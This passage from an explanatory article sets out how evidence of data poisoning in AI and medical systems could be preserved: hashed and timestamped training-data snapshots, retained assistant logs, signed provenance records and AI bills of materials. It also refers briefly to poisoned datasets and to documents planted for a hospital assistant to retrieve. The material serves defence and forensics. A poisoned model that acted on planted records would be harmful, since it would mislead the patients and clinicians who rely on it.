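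However, Abtahi and colleagues also acknowledge that both laws allow some processing for health care operations and legitimate security purposes. They describe the difficulties as operational hurdles, not insurmountable legal barriers. A hospital would need a formal monitoring procedure and a documented reason for it. Depending on the work, it might also need ethics board approval, data-sharing agreements, or records with identifying details removed.

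This concession weakens the paradox considerably. A hospital can set up routine security monitoring before it suspects anyone, as banks do to detect fraud. But many hospitals still avoid large-scale searches of patient records because they fear breaking the rules. Clearer guidance from regulators might help more than a change in the law.

The fake-patient attack would also be hard to keep secret because it requires paying hundreds of people to lie to doctors. One of them might talk, or a bank might notice the payments. An employee acting alone to alter scans leaves no such trail, so the hospital's access logs become much more important.

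### Keeping evidence for later

Developers could keep, at little expense, much of the evidence that disappears before the harm surfaces. A developer can save a dated snapshot of its training data, sign a list of the files' hashes and have an independent service timestamp the list. Years later, investigators can use the list to check that they have the original snapshot.

The hashes alone are not enough, because nobody can recover a document from its hash. For the 3.2 billion documents behind the Allen Institute's largest open model, 32-byte hashes would take up about 100 gigabytes. The text itself, at about four bytes per token, would need

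4.6 trillion × 4 bytes ≈ 18 terabytes

which fits on one or two large disks. Copyright claims and requests to delete personal data may be bigger obstacles than storage. A developer that has to remove a document can at least record its hash, source and date of removal.

Application logs are smaller still. If a hospital assistant answers 300 questions a day and each log entry takes 20 kilobytes, ten years of logs come to about 22 gigabytes. The bigger problem is the privacy risk of keeping patients' questions for so long. One compromise is to delete the questions after a few months but keep the model version and the identifiers and hashes of the retrieved documents. This would show which answers used a planted document, but not what the assistant told each patient.

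In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The voluntary guidance recommends tracking where data came from in a signed record that people can add to but not alter, checking hashes when data are stored or moved, and using digital signatures to authenticate changes. It also advises securely erasing storage devices before reuse, which is sensible for confidential data but could destroy evidence if nobody has saved a signed copy elsewhere.

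Hershkovitz wants research into adding signatures and provenance information at the earliest stages of creating datasets and models. A signed copy of a poisoned dataset would help investigators work out when the false records were added, but it couldn't identify the author of an anonymous web page.

Organisations also need a list of what went into each product, often called an AI bill of materials. It would name the exact version of the base model, the fine-tuning datasets, the encoder, the document stores and the supplier of each part. If a supplier discovers in 2031 that it sold a poisoned dataset in 2028, hospitals with such lists can quickly check whether they use an affected product. The lists can only be as complete as the information suppliers provide, and a developer may not know which older model wrote some of its training data.
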